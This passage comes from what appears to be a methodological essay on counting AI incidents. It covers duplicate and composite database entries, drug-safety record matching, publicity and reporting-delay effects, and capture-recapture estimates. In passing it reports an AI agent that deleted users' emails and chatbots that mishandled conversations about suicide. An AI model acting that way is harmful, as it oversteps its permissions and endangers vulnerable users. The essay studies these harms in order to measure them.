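The case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died in February 2024, seems to have spread across years in the same way. His mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI that October, according to the AI Incident Database. AIM has a November 2024 entry about his death, *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024). Two entries from 2025, *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025) and *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025), include articles about what appears to be the same lawsuit. Old cases therefore keep adding entries alongside new ones, which raises the counts for later years even if the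 number of new cases stays the same.

Duplicates can also appear inside the four-day window. On 28 February 2026 AIM added *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), which combines two stories about OpenClaw, software for running AI agents on one's own computer. In one, the agent deleted users' emails. The other concerns ClawJacked, a flaw that let malicious websites take over such agents. A day later AIM added *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026), which covers only ClawJacked. The two summaries were probably too different for AIM's software to merge them.

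Composite stories add entries that match no single event. On 29 August 2026, AIM recorded a monthly statistic from the Loss of Control Observatory as one incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The Observatory had collected over 300 cases for July. A count of events should treat this entry as zero, with a note pointing to the Observatory's own data. Counting it as 300 would be worse than counting it as one, because some of those cases may already have their own entries.

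### What cleaning did to one count

Mengesha and colleagues tested how much this matters for one kind of harm. They counted conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among users in the United States. They used a language model to search both databases for matching entries from 2024 and 2025, then inspected the results.

The researchers found 8 matching entries in AIM for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most were reports of physical self-harm or the resulting lawsuits, or composite stories about chatbots' tendency to respond badly. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. One of the three was a murder-suicide, so they counted four harms for 2025.

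AIID had 2 matches for 2024, both suicides. Its 12 matches for 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers had provoked harmful answers, and three composite stories. The language model also estimated how many harms each entry represented, and its estimates for the 12 entries totaled 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all of that came from two of the composites, a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Neither is a count of people harmed by a chatbot, and a user who mentions suicide may well have received a good answer.

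| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, all matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| AIM, without duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AIID, all matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| AIID, estimated number of harms | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 |
| AIID, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Both databases show a tripling when only individual cases are counted, but their agreement is weak evidence because they draw on many of the same news stories and the counts are tiny. If such cases had been equally frequent in both years, at least three of AIM's four would still fall in 2025 about 31% of the time, and at least six of AIID's eight about 14% of the time. The cleaned counts are compatible with no growth or with growth much faster than a tripling. They also cover very little of the harm in question, since the same researchers estimate from company data that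 chatbots mishandled millions of such conversations in each year.

Cleaning removed 7 of AIM's 8 entries for 2024 and 74 of its 77 for 2025. The results of any study that relies on AIM therefore depend heavily on how well it handles duplicates and composites. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM. They excluded duplicates but took each incident's date from the source database. If they kept a late entry for a case, the case could be counted in the wrong year.

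### Record matching in drug safety

The US database of drug side effects, FAERS, has the same problem. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may each report the same reaction. When a doctor describes a case in a medical journal, several companies that sell the drug may each submit it. The FDA gives each case a number that follow-up reports share, so analysts can easily remove some of the repetition by keeping only the latest version of each case. This doesn't remove reports of the same reaction that arrived separately, because they have different numbers.

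The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the World Health Organization's global database of side-effect reports, looks for duplicate reports with a statistical method called vigiMatch. It scores pairs of reports by comparing details including the patient's age and sex, the country, the date, the drugs and the reactions. Agreement raises the score, disagreement lowers it, and a missing detail leaves it unchanged. Rarer shared details add more to the score. Two reports of the same rare blood disorder with the same date of onset may well concern one patient, while two reports of a headache probably concern different people, since so many reports mention headaches.

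The same approach works for AI incidents. A database of 10,000 entries might include one from March about a pharmacy's chatbot that told a 71-year-old man in Leeds to double his dose of a blood thinner, which put him in hospital. An entry from June might describe a Leeds family who are suing over a chatbot's advice to their father, also 71, but it might leave out the company's name and date the event to February.

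The database's entries form about 50 million possible pairs, so a program would first narrow them down, for instance to pairs that share a country or a type of harm. For each remaining pair, it would estimate how likely the observed agreement or disagreement would be if both entries described the same event, and divide that by how likely it would be if they described different events, to get a factor. The percentages here are invented, but an analyst could estimate real ones from pairs that people have already checked.

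| Detail | March entry | June entry | Chance if same event | Chance if different events | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | chatbot | chatbot | 95% | 25% | 3.8 |
| Harm | wrong medical advice | wrong medical advice | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| City | Leeds | Leeds | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| Victim's age | 71 | 71 | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| Company | named | missing | | | 1 |
| Month of event | March | February | 10% | 92% | 0.11 |

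Multiplying the factors gives about 2.7 million. (vigiMatch adds their logarithms, which is equivalent.) The odds of a match also depend on how common duplicates are, and most pairs in a database are not duplicates. If only one pair in 10,000 describes the same event, the odds that these two do are 2.7 million divided by 10,000, or about 270 to 1. Merging them is reasonable despite the conflicting months.

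The matching city raises the odds that the two entries describe the same event more than any other detail, because Leeds appears in so few entries. If both entries had said London, and London appeared in 2% of all entries, the factor for the city would be 45 instead of 900 and the odds would be about 13 to 1. If the June entry about Leeds had left out the man's age, the odds would be about 3 to 1, and a person should read both entries before anyone merges them.

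Multiplication assumes the details are independent, and sometimes they are not. Ten families might sue one company on the same day, through the same law firm, with nearly identical complaints. Their cases would agree on almost everything except the victims' names, so a difference in names should count as very strong evidence that two cases are separate events.

An exact identifier is better still where one exists. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) combined aviation records from 128 sources into 279,485 occurrences. Its program first joined records that shared exact details, such as an aircraft's registration and the date, and scored only the rest. AI incidents have no registration numbers, but many have a court case number or a named victim. Adam Raine's name appears in AIM's summaries from August 2025 and April 2026, so a search for the name would have joined those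 two. The November summary leaves it out, but some headlines in that entry include it.

### Missed duplicates and wrong merges

Any matching method will miss some duplicates, which makes the count too high, and merge some separate events, which makes it too low. A stricter threshold for merging reduces wrong merges but misses more duplicates. These errors distort growth in the count only if the share of events they affect changes over time, and there are reasons to expect that it will.

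Missed duplicates increase when each event gets more coverage. Suppose that 100 events happen in each of two years. Each event gets an entry when it is first reported, and 40% of later bursts of news, such as those about a lawsuit or a parliamentary hearing, create a duplicate entry. If events from the first year average 0.5 later bursts and events from the second average 2.5, the database will have 120 entries for the first year and 200 for the second, a 67% rise with no change in the number of events. Removing 80% of the duplicates reduces the counts to 104 and 120, which still leaves a false rise of 15%.

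Coverage per event can rise while events become rarer. Kolomiiets cites van der Meer and colleagues, who found that news attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became less frequent.

Wrong merges hide some growth, because the number of pairs that a program can confuse rises roughly with the square of the number of events. Suppose the program wrongly merges one pair of separate events in 10,000. With 1,000 events, there are about 500,000 pairs and 50 wrong merges, which leaves 950 events. With 2,000 events, there are about 2 million pairs and 200 wrong merges, which leaves 1,800. The count then rises by 89%, although the number of events doubled.

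Kolomiiets checked by hand 60 merges drawn at random from the 3,441 that the scoring program had made automatically and found no errors, so the true rate of wrong merges is probably below 6%. Kolomiiets did not try to measure how many duplicates the program missed. The program tends to leave records separate when a match is uncertain.

To estimate how many duplicates were missed, an analyst can draw a random sample of entries and search the whole database for others about the same event. Each sampled entry counts as one divided by the number of entries about its event, so an entry without duplicates counts as one and an entry with one duplicate counts as a half. The average of these values, multiplied by the number of entries in the database, estimates the number of distinct events.

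Suppose a database has 10,000 entries for one year and 20,000 for the next. In a sample of 100 from the first year, 70 entries have no duplicates, 20 belong to events with two entries and 10 belong to events with four. Dividing each group by its number of entries per event gives 70 + 10 + 2.5, or 82.5 events, so the year had about 8,250. In the second year's sample, the groups are 40, 40 and 20, which gives 65 events, so that year had about 13,000. The number of entries doubled, but the number of events rose by only about 58%.

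This works only if the analyst first dates every entry by when the harm occurred. All three AIM entries about Adam Raine would then fall in April 2025, and each would count as a third of an event.

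## Separating more reporting from more incidents

After an analyst removes false entries and duplicates, the count of recorded events still depends on the capture probability. In the invented example of an AI product, recorded events tripled while harmful events rose by only half, and an analyst could not have learned why from the entries.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a comparison between two periods is more robust than the estimate for either period, because "stable sources of bias and uncertainty cancel out" if the measurement protocol stays the same.

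### When a bias cancels

The arithmetic behind this argument is correct. A database that catches only 2% of events in both years still shows the right growth rate, just as strict checks preserve the trend if they let through the same share of real incidents every year.

Suppose 1,000 events happen each year, but the probability that the database captures each one rises from 2% to 5%. The count goes from 20 to 50, which is 2.5 times as many, although the number of events hasn't changed. Conversely, if events double from 1,000 to 2,000 while the capture probability falls from 5% to 2%, the count drops from 50 to 40. The growth in the count is the growth in events multiplied by the growth in the capture probability. The count therefore grows at the same rate as events only when the capture probability stays constant.

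A fixed protocol holds constant what the analyst controls, such as the choice of database and the search terms. But a rise in recorded incidents may still not mean that more incidents occurred, because victims' suspicion of AI, companies' willingness to admit failures and newspapers' interest in the stories can all change from year to year.

Better reporting can raise a database's count more when the capture probability starts low. If a database already catches 80% of some kind of event, better reporting can raise its count by at most a quarter. If it catches 2%, better reporting could raise the count up to fiftyfold. The cancellation argument is therefore most trustworthy for events that databases mostly catch, such as fatal robotaxi crashes, and least trustworthy for events they mostly miss, such as harm in private conversations.

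### What publicity does to reports about medicines

Reports can rise sharply without a similar rise in incidents, as drug regulators have seen. Since 1973, GlaxoSmithKline's Eltroxin had been the only thyroid hormone medicine that New Zealand's government approved and funded. In 2007 the company moved production from Canada to Germany. According to *The Nocebo Effect*, a review of the research, the active ingredient stayed the same, but the inert ingredients changed, and the new tablets differed in colour, size, markings, taste and how quickly they dissolved on the tongue. New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years. It then received more than 1,400 in 18 months, about 2,000 times the earlier monthly rate.

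The review treats this as a nocebo effect, in which people feel real symptoms because they expect a treatment to harm them. Publicity can also prompt people to report symptoms they already had and would otherwise have blamed on age or stress. This is stimulated reporting in the strict sense, and it probably matters more for AI than the nocebo effect does. For example, someone who lost money to a convincing phone call five years ago would have blamed a human impersonator, but today the same person may well suspect a cloned voice.

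But the surge in New Zealand doesn't prove that the new tablets were harmless. The same change reached Israel in February 2011. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes how health workers there began to hear of patients with overactive or underactive thyroids without knowing that the formulation had changed. Publicity about the change can hardly explain those first complaints. Some of the New Zealand reports may therefore have described a real effect too, although the 2,000-fold rise in reports doesn't measure the size of that effect.

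In 2017, a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox came to market in France amid heavy press coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, French patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, 42% of all those collected. In Nice, experts reviewed 1,544 patient reports, of which 1,372 concerned Levothyrox, and found no pharmacological reason for the surge. All other drugs account for about 44,000 reports, so Levothyrox increased the national total by roughly 70%. A chart of side effects reported in France in 2017 would have made medicines in general look much more dangerous.

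The French medicines agency later checked using data that did not depend on anyone choosing to report. It compared more than two million patients on the old and new formulas and found no increase in deaths or hospital admissions, though patients on the new formula visited doctors slightly more often.

The timing of reports can also help to separate a product's effects from those of its publicity. New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different brand of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. The critical newspaper articles listed in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* appeared in February and April 2018. Reports should rise soon after the switch if the new tablets caused the symptoms, or after the articles if the news caused them. In a related paper, Kate MacKrill and colleagues found that reports rose after the news coverage. An analyst can make the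 same comparison for an AI product by marking its release and the first big story about it on a chart of incident reports.

Reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber observed that British reports of adverse reactions to a group of new anti-inflammatory drugs peaked around the end of the drugs' second year on the market and then declined, although doctors kept prescribing more of them. This is now called the Weber effect. Something similar would happen with AI incidents if newspapers covered the first lawyer to cite cases invented by AI but not later ones.

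However, Keith Hoffman and colleagues (2014) found that most of 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 did not show this pattern in US reports. The same group also compared reporting before and after FDA safety alerts for 100 drugs. To see what chance would produce, they made the same comparison around sham dates with no alert. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham dates.

An official warning usually has little effect on the number of reports, while a national scare can multiply it many times over. Because the effect varies so much, analysts can't apply a standard correction, such as assuming that publicity always doubles the count. A critic who dismisses a rise as publicity should be able to name the publicity and show that the rise followed it.

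### What aviation shows about press attention

Most AI incident entries depend on the press. Aviation is a good test of whether press attention follows real events, because crashes are officially recorded. For *Mediatization and the disproportionate attention to negative news*, van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues (2019) collected 9,443 articles about aircraft crashes from four national Dutch newspapers between 1991 and 2015. To adjust for changes in newspaper size, they measured these as a share of all articles the newspapers published each year. That share rose over the period while the number of commercial crashes fell. The trend coefficients were 0.60 for attention and −0.93 for crashes, apparently on a standardised scale where 1 is a perfectly straight rise.

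*Do news media kill?* (2022) found a similar mismatch in American news from 1996 to 2017, where air and road accidents became more prominent in a way that real trends did not explain. Kolomiiets cites this study for the rise in news attention per fatal aviation accident.

These studies measure the amount of coverage. A major airliner crash makes the news in any year, so more articles about it would mostly be duplicates. But the typical AI incident is small, and an editor who wants more stories about AI incidents will run some that would earlier have gone unreported. Growing interest in AI incidents can therefore raise the capture probability.

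Accidents may also affect how often aviation staff file voluntary reports. Kolomiiets cites Gao and colleagues, who found that accidents in US commercial aviation "Granger-cause" voluntary reports, meaning that past accident numbers improve a forecast of reports that already uses past reports. Crews may become more willing to report after a crash, although a shared cause, such as a spell of bad weather, could produce the same pattern. Kolomiiets also cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece said that worries about blame, stigma and their careers kept them from reporting.

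### When the editors look harder

A few contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) can by themselves change the probability that it records an incident. The roundups by Daniel Atherton, the editor who supplies most entries, show how search effort affects the totals.

AIID added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July, a 37% rise from the first period to the last. But the event dates Atherton lists do not point to a sudden acceleration in incidents in the summer of 2026.

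Of the 108 entries in the first batch, 62 describe events from the same three months, 45 describe earlier events and one has no date. Of the first 122 entries in the May to July batch, 41 describe events from that quarter, 78 describe older events and 3 have no date. If the 3 undated entries and the batch's remaining 26 entries all described events from the quarter, the total would be 70, 13% more than the 62 from the winter. If the remaining 26 followed the pattern of the first 122, the total would be about 50, fewer than in the winter.

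That would not show that harm fell, because editors who spend time on old cases have less time for new ones. Between February and April, Atherton was already searching the Balkan press for incidents that the database had missed. The summer batch contains the Kosovo collection and five consecutive entries, Incidents 1487 to 1491, about people who reportedly used ChatGPT before attacks or killings. These events took place in Florida, Finland, Israel and Maine between February 2025 and April 2026, so someone evidently went looking for cases on this theme.

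### Why recent months look incomplete

A chart can count entries by the date the database added them, which shows how busy the editors were, or by the date of the event, which comes closer to showing how often incidents happened. Counts by event date are always too low for the most recent months, because many of those events have not been added yet.

The first 122 entries in the batch from May to July 2026 included at least 37 events from 2025 and only 4 from 2024. If Stanford HAI counted its 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024 before May, adding these late entries gives at least 399 and 237, a rise of 68% instead of 55%. In this case the delay made growth look smaller. But at least 6 of the 37 came from the special search in Kosovo, so some of the extra growth reflects where the editor chose to look.

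Incident dates are not always exact. AIID dates a Facebook deepfake of the British consumer adviser Martin Lewis to 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder, and it dates many other events to the first of a month.

The simpler of two ways to handle the delay is to compare years at the same age. For example, the 2024 events in the database at the end of January 2025 can be compared with the 2025 events in it at the end of January 2026. This requires an old copy of the database, or the sequence of entry numbers and the dates when editors added them.

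Epidemiologists often use the other method, called nowcasting. They estimate from past cases what share of events is reported within a given time, then divide the recent count by that share. Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve of reporting delays to reports about autonomous vehicles. Its parameters imply that about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days, 74% within 90 days and 88% within a year. If a database holds 20 events from a month ago, the estimated eventual total is 20 divided by 0.59, or about 34.

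Half of the reports on this curve arrive within about 17 days, but the average delay in the data was 170 days because a few arrive very late. The correction is therefore sensitive to rare cases, and it assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. For deepfakes, the same researchers found a median delay of one day between event and report since 2021, so they corrected only the latest four months of their data, which ended in September 2025. A few months later, AIID added at least seven advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria with purported deepfakes of doctors and other well-known people, all from 2023 or 2024. The press may have reported them promptly, but AIID added them more than a year later. A delay curve based on the dates of news articles leaves out the time between an article's publication and its submission to the database.

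### Correcting for changes in attention

Delay is only about when an event arrives. Other corrections try to deal with whether it arrives at all.

One option is a **fixed panel of sources**. The analyst picks outlets or contributors that were active throughout the period, such as 50 newspapers, and counts only the events they reported. If the full database grows from 100 events to 250 but the panel's events grow from 60 to 90, the panel's growth is 50%, and the rest of the increase comes from sources that joined later or reported more than before. This is a good first check and needs no statistics. However, panel members can change their reporting habits. The four Dutch newspapers were a fixed panel, and their attention to crashes still rose. A panel also misses real growth in places its members don't cover.

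Another option is to put a **media-attention index** into a regression. A count regression estimates how the expected number of entries depends on several things at once:

**log(expected entries) = a + b × time + c × attention + log(exposure)**

The coefficient *b* is the growth that remains after the model accounts for attention and use. Abraham and colleagues applied this approach to deepfakes, using worldwide Google searches for the word "deepfake" as the index. To measure exposure, they counted the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave to eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They used a negative binomial model, which allows for counts that vary much more than chance would produce.

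The estimated rate ratio for attention was 1.88, meaning that a one-unit rise in the index went with 88% more entries. But the p-value was 0.121, which implies a 95% range of roughly 0.85 to 4.2, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a quadrupling of entries. More data would narrow the range but would not separate publicity from real harm, because people also search for "deepfake" when deepfakes have harmed someone. If a real wave of fraud drives both the searches and the entries, the regression will attribute part of the real growth to publicity and remove it.

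### Comparing a count with a known series

An analyst can separate more reporting from more incidents by using a **comparison category**, a kind of event whose true frequency is known or steady. Suppose regulators record 100 collisions in each of two years, and a news-based database contains 5 of them in the first year and 10 in the second. The database has become twice as likely to include a collision, so the analyst might halve its second-year counts of other kinds of incident before comparing the two years.

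California nearly provides such a category. Companies that test autonomous vehicles there must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, whether or not a journalist hears of it. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID's entries on autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting AIID by two months to allow for delays in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

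The weak correlation between AIID's incidents and the collisions is partly due to small numbers. The AIID series averaged 0.62 incidents a month with a variance of 0.75. Chance alone would give a variance about equal to the average, so most of the monthly variation was chance. Even if AIID's expected count had followed the collisions perfectly, the correlation would probably not have been much above 0.4. The two series also cover different things, since AIID includes incidents outside California, problems other than collisions, and Tesla's driver assistance.

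In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the company suspended its service. Cruise's collisions in the DMV's records dropped to nearly zero, but AIID's series was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The difference is well within what chance could produce, but the series rose when collisions fell, and the researchers attribute the rise to a spike in coverage.

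A correction for changes in how one category is reported may not apply to another. Robotaxis are visible on public roads and reporters follow them closely, so a change in how well the press covers them may be unrelated to how well it covers tax chatbots.

### Marking breaks in the series

When a database changes its rules, the analyst should mark a break in the series and compare only periods on the same side. The OECD's monitor, AIM, needs a break at November 2024, when language models replaced its older classifier. If both methods have processed the same months, the analyst can convert counts from one side to the scale of the other. For example, if the old method finds 200 incidents in six months of articles and the new one finds 300 in the same articles, dividing later counts by 1.5 puts them on the old scale. The factor may differ between kinds of harm, so it is safer to calculate one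 for each kind. No such factor exists for practices that drift slowly, such as how hard an editor searches.

An algorithm can also search for breaks that nobody announced. Abraham and colleagues used one called PELT, which splits a series where its average level shifts. In AIID's vehicle incidents, it found breaks in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024. In the DMV's collision data, it found them in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. Only February 2021 and November 2024 appear in both. A break in a news-based series may reflect a change in incidents on the roads, in press coverage or in the editors' work.

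### Inferring phases from counts

Abraham and colleagues built these corrections into a larger method borrowed from epidemic control. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case numbers, and they often classified the situation into phases instead of waiting for exact rates. The researchers propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded a case.
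2. **Rare occurrence:** cases appear now and then.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** cases grow faster than use of the system.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** cases settle at a high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** cases continue, but less often and with less severe harm.
6. **Rare and mitigated:** safeguards work and cases are few.

The method corrects the counts for reporting delay and, where the data allow, for exposure and attention. It then gives each month a risk score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations, and a trend based on the preceding three months. It assigns a phase by comparing the score and the trend with fixed thresholds.

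The test covered 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, with 565 reports, from July 2014 to February 2025. AIID had no incident in 57% of those 128 months. The rules never placed a month in either of the rare phases, and any month with even one incident landed in an endemic or expanding phase. That is a strange result for a type of event that averages fewer than one case a month.

The paper also applied the rules separately to the DMV's collisions. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of the months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance, is therefore (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or about 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper concludes that no such model can determine the phase by itself and that experts should decide, with the model as one input.

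To show what experts could add, the researchers read the AIID reports without consulting the DMV data and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. These choices are sensible, but the researchers already knew the industry's history, and they acknowledge that such events mark changes in deployment rather than in how dangerous each car is. A fairer test would ask people who had never seen the collision data to identify phases from the same reports, then compare those phases with the ones in the DMV data.

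There is no official series on deepfakes to compare with. The researchers analysed 296 incidents with 1,114 reports from March 2017 to September 2025, and simplified the six phases to three. The model classified the first 60 months as dormant and the last 43, from March 2022, as endemic and unmitigated. The result held when they changed the model's settings, but if AIID became better at finding deepfakes in 2022, every version of the model would contain the same error.

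The explanation for the break is weak too. The paper links March 2022 to the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023. A jump in attention is at least as plausible, because a deepfake of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender made headlines around the world in March 2022. The six-phase rules had classified the period as endemic and mitigated, but the researchers relabeled it "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk.

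### How much reporting would have to change

None of these corrections recovers the true trend, but a **tipping-point calculation** can show how much reporting would have to change to explain the whole rise. It needs only the two counts. If the count grew by some factor while real incidents stayed level, the capture probability must have grown by the same factor.

AIID's count rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. The table shows what this rise means for the number of incidents under different assumptions about reporting. It assumes that false entries and duplicates made up the same share of the count in both years.

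| Growth in the capture probability | Change in real incidents |
|---|---|
| None | up 55% |
| 25% | up 24% |
| 55% | none |
| 100% | down 22% |

If the share of incidents that AIID records rose by 55%, that would explain its growth from 2024 to 2025 without any increase in incidents. If 70% of events passed each of the six filters in 2024, a rise to about 75% at each would be enough to produce that change. Because AIID has few contributors, one person could also produce the same growth. If one editor supplies three quarters of a year's entries and submits 73% more the next year, the total rises by 55% even if everyone else submits the same number. Real incidents probably did increase, given how much more people used AI, but AIID's growth is too small to establish it.

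Better reporting is less likely to explain all of a large increase, especially for kinds of harm that a database already covers well, because a database can't record more than 100% of incidents. The yearly number of confirmed attacks in the *AI Hacking Incidents* collection, for example, has risen about fivefold since 2024. Better reporting could explain that entire rise only if the collection recorded no more than 20% of such attacks in 2024. If it recorded 30%, better reporting could explain at most a 3.3-fold rise, and real attacks must have grown by at least half. Even a rough estimate of how many incidents the database misses therefore makes this calculation much more useful.

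## Estimating how many incidents go unrecorded

Drug-safety researchers have tried to measure how many side effects never reach the regulators. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, the reporting system was missing 94% of the side effects that researchers had found. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

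To estimate how many drug side effects go unreported, researchers first count side effects more thoroughly, then check how many of them someone reported. In England, researchers used prescription records to find everyone who had received one of ten new drugs. They then asked the patients' doctors which suspected side effects they had seen and which they had reported. Researchers can also pick a reaction so severe that it is hard to overlook. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off. The study found 674 episodes over six years. The national reporting programme had received reports of 4% of them, or about 27.

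When researchers can't trace individual patients, they can estimate underreporting by comparing rates. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) does this for two kinds of eye drops, comparing reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively monitored patients. If the monitored patients had 20 reactions per 10,000 doses and the reporting system received one report per 10,000, the system would be capturing about 5% of reactions. This method requires knowing how much of the product people use.

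If 94% of side effects go unreported, each report represents about 17 side effects. At 82%, each represents between 5 and 6, and at 98%, each represents 50. A regulator with 100 reports could therefore be seeing the result of about 560 side effects or 5,000. Serious reactions are often missed too. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share unreported was still 85%, although staff at one Australian hospital had reported about 72% of 81 severe skin reactions.

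Multiplying the number of entries in an AI database by 17 would be a mistake because there is so much variation within medicine, and especially because AI incidents mostly reach the databases through the press.

### Which AI harms the databases miss

The closest thing to such a study for AI is an estimate by Mengesha and colleagues of how many of the chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm described above were mishandled. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning, and had published figures on how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of the number of American chatbot users, assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and arrived at about 2.4 million mishandled conversations in 2024 and 4 million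 in 2025.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held six individual cases for 2025, or about 1.5 for every million such conversations. But most of those conversations presumably did not end in an injury, and the press mainly hears about the ones that do. The captured share would be far higher if only deaths were counted, though nobody knows how high. An estimate of the share of AI incidents that the databases miss is therefore meaningful only if it defines what counts as an incident.

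Because of the six filters, databases are least likely to miss sudden, public harm and most likely to miss slow, private harm. Mengesha and colleagues place other cases in between, including biased algorithms that end up in court, harms that academic surveys uncover, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for security reasons.

Jiao and colleagues give growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and lasting difficulty in managing emotions as examples of slow harm to children. Such harms rarely produce an event that a newspaper can date. All 1,331 incidents in their study came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none through a child's own account.

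The databases also miss harm outside the English-speaking world, as one editor found by searching Kosovo's press. Many more incidents have probably gone unrecorded in countries where nobody has looked.

Differences in how readily people report can change an estimate a great deal. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) shows that the share of a group that suffered harm cannot be worked out from reports alone. For example, people in one district might complain about a bank's algorithm 1.5 times as often as the bank's customers in general. If those it harmed complain at twice the general rate, and the others at the general rate, then half of the district has been harmed. If those it harmed complain at four times the general rate, only a sixth of the district has been harmed.

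### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching another batch. If 40% of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 40% of all the fish. Epidemiologists apply this method, called capture-recapture, to lists of patients.

The overlap between two lists of incidents can be used to estimate the total number. If list A has 400 incidents, list B has 300, and 120 are on both, then A contains 40% of the incidents on B. If A also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 400 / 0.4, or 1,000. In general, the estimate is the size of A times the size of B, divided by the overlap.

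| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On list A** | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| **Not on list A** | 180 | 420 (estimated) | 600 (estimated) |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 (estimated) | 1,000 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 580 different incidents, so the method implies that another 420 are on neither list. The 95% range for the estimated total of 1,000 is roughly 880 to 1,120, accounting only for chance.

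That narrow range is valid only if the method's assumptions hold. Suppose both lists draw only on news stories, and a further 2,000 incidents never reached the news. The true total is then 3,000, but neither list could have included those 2,000, so the overlap doesn't change and the estimate is still 1,000. List A would then contain 13% of all incidents, although the method puts its share at 40%.

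Less extreme differences between incidents also distort the estimate, because the method assumes that every incident is equally likely to get onto a given list. For example, there might be 500 loud incidents, which A records 70% of the time and B 50% of the time, and 500 quiet ones, which each list records 10% of the time. A would again have 400 incidents and B 300, but now 180 would be on both, and the estimate would drop to 667. An analyst who can tell loud from quiet can make a separate estimate for each group, which gives 500 and 500. But the estimate for quiet incidents depends on just five that appear on both lists. With three it would be 833, and with seven it would be 357.

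The lists must also be independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one does not make it more likely to be on the other. If B's editors copy 100 more incidents from A, B grows to 400, the overlap grows to 220 and the estimate falls to about 730. This is a problem for AI databases because AIAAIC submits incidents to AIID.

Finally, both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and the analyst must recognise every incident that appears on both. If a program finds only 80 of the 120 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 1,500.

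No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on the method but don't use it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, with 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC and another 6,129 from AIM. Capture-recapture would also require knowing how many of the 2,872 AIM had recorded. If it was 1,000, the estimated total would be about 20,500 incidents, and if it was 500, about 38,000.

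The method used to merge the databases would probably make the overlap between them look too small. The language model was told to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. That makes sense for building a list, but in capture-recapture every missed merge raises the estimate. The program also compared only records dated within 45 days of each other, unless they shared an article link or an AIID number. AIID's entry for Adam Raine's death is dated April 2025 and AIM's earliest entry of it is from August, so matching them would depend on a shared link.

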